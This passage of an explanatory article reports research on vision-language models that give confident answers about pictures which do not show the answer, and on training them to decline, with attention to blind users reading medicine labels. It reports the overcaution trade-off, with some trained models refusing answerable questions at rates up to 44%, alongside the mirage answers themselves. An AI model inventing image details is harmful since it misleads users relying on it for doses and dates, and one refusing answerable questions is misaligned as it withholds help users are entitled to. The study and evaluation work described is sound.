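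The researchers applied this recipe 15 times to ten open models and tested each result on 1,000 new questions. The models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with unsuitable pictures before training, and to between 3% and 18% after. These rates are probably somewhat high, because the automatic judge counted more mirages than people did. The next table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs.

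| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage answers, black picture | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage answers, wrong picture of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage answers, wrong picture of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declined although the picture was right | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The third row probably matters most for a blind user. Someone who asks for an expiry date but photographs the wrong side of the packet has sent the right kind of picture, but one that doesn't show the answer. The trained model still gave mirage answers to almost a quarter of such questions.

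The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the model also declined questions it should have answered, at a rate that varied from 3.5% to 25% between runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3, mirage answers fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44% of the questions it should have answered.

Developers can adjust the balance between mirage answers and unnecessary refusals after training. In one version of the Qwen model, making the first token of a refusal less likely cut unnecessary refusals from 29% to 10%, but raised mirage answers from 6% to 10%. Prompting the untrained model to abstain when necessary reduced mirage answers to 7%, but led to 38% unnecessary refusals. Telling the untrained model to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 45% to 90%, so an app that asks for short, direct answers should also permit "I can't tell".

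A real photograph of a medicine box is more likely to show the right box with the dose half out of focus than to be black or completely unrelated. Søgaard told Hildebrandt that standard tests rarely measure how models handle such blurred photographs and partial text. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred some suitable pictures, one trained model's refusals rose from 29% to 63%. The increase is in the right direction, but the figures don't separate pictures that had become unreadable from those that were still clear enough to read.

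### How to express doubt

A refusal is most useful when it includes a next step. "The dose is out of focus; move the phone back and try again" helps more than "I can't answer that". If the user can't take a better photograph, "The dose is either 6 mg or 8 mg" at least lets them know what to ask a sighted person.

Vague hedges are less helpful. One participant in the variations study wondered why a description said that an object "appears to be" a baseball card but named the team without a hedge. Another trusted a description of a chart because it contained no words like "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart had some of the most factual errors. Such words are part of a describer's style, so a warning should depend on something the system has measured, such as disagreement between models or a low score on a check. It should also apply to a particular claim, because a general notice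 that AI can make mistakes doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a stated dose.

People disagree about the best form. Chen and colleagues offered four ways to show how many descriptions supported a detail:

| Form | Example | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Source | marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini) | 5 |
| Percentage | marble (56%) | 4 |
| No indicator | marble or glass or wood | 4 |
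| Words | marble (moderately supported) | 2 |

Several participants found the words ambiguous. A listener could also easily take 56% as the chance that the table is marble, when it only means that marble appears in five of the nine descriptions. "Five of nine descriptions say marble" avoids this misunderstanding. Since preferences vary so much, users should be able to choose the form and to hear warnings only for the kinds of detail that matter to them.

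Commercial products have been slow to adopt such warnings. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report from December, covers a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. The review found that major commercial systems don't indicate how reliable each output is, and don't interrupt what they are doing to warn of hazards. It proposes that the device and user work together differently depending on the task.

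Developers who add these warnings should test them with blind people on both ordinary and difficult photographs. They should count the false claims users catch and the true claims users wrongly reject, because a warning could make people doubt everything without helping them find the errors.
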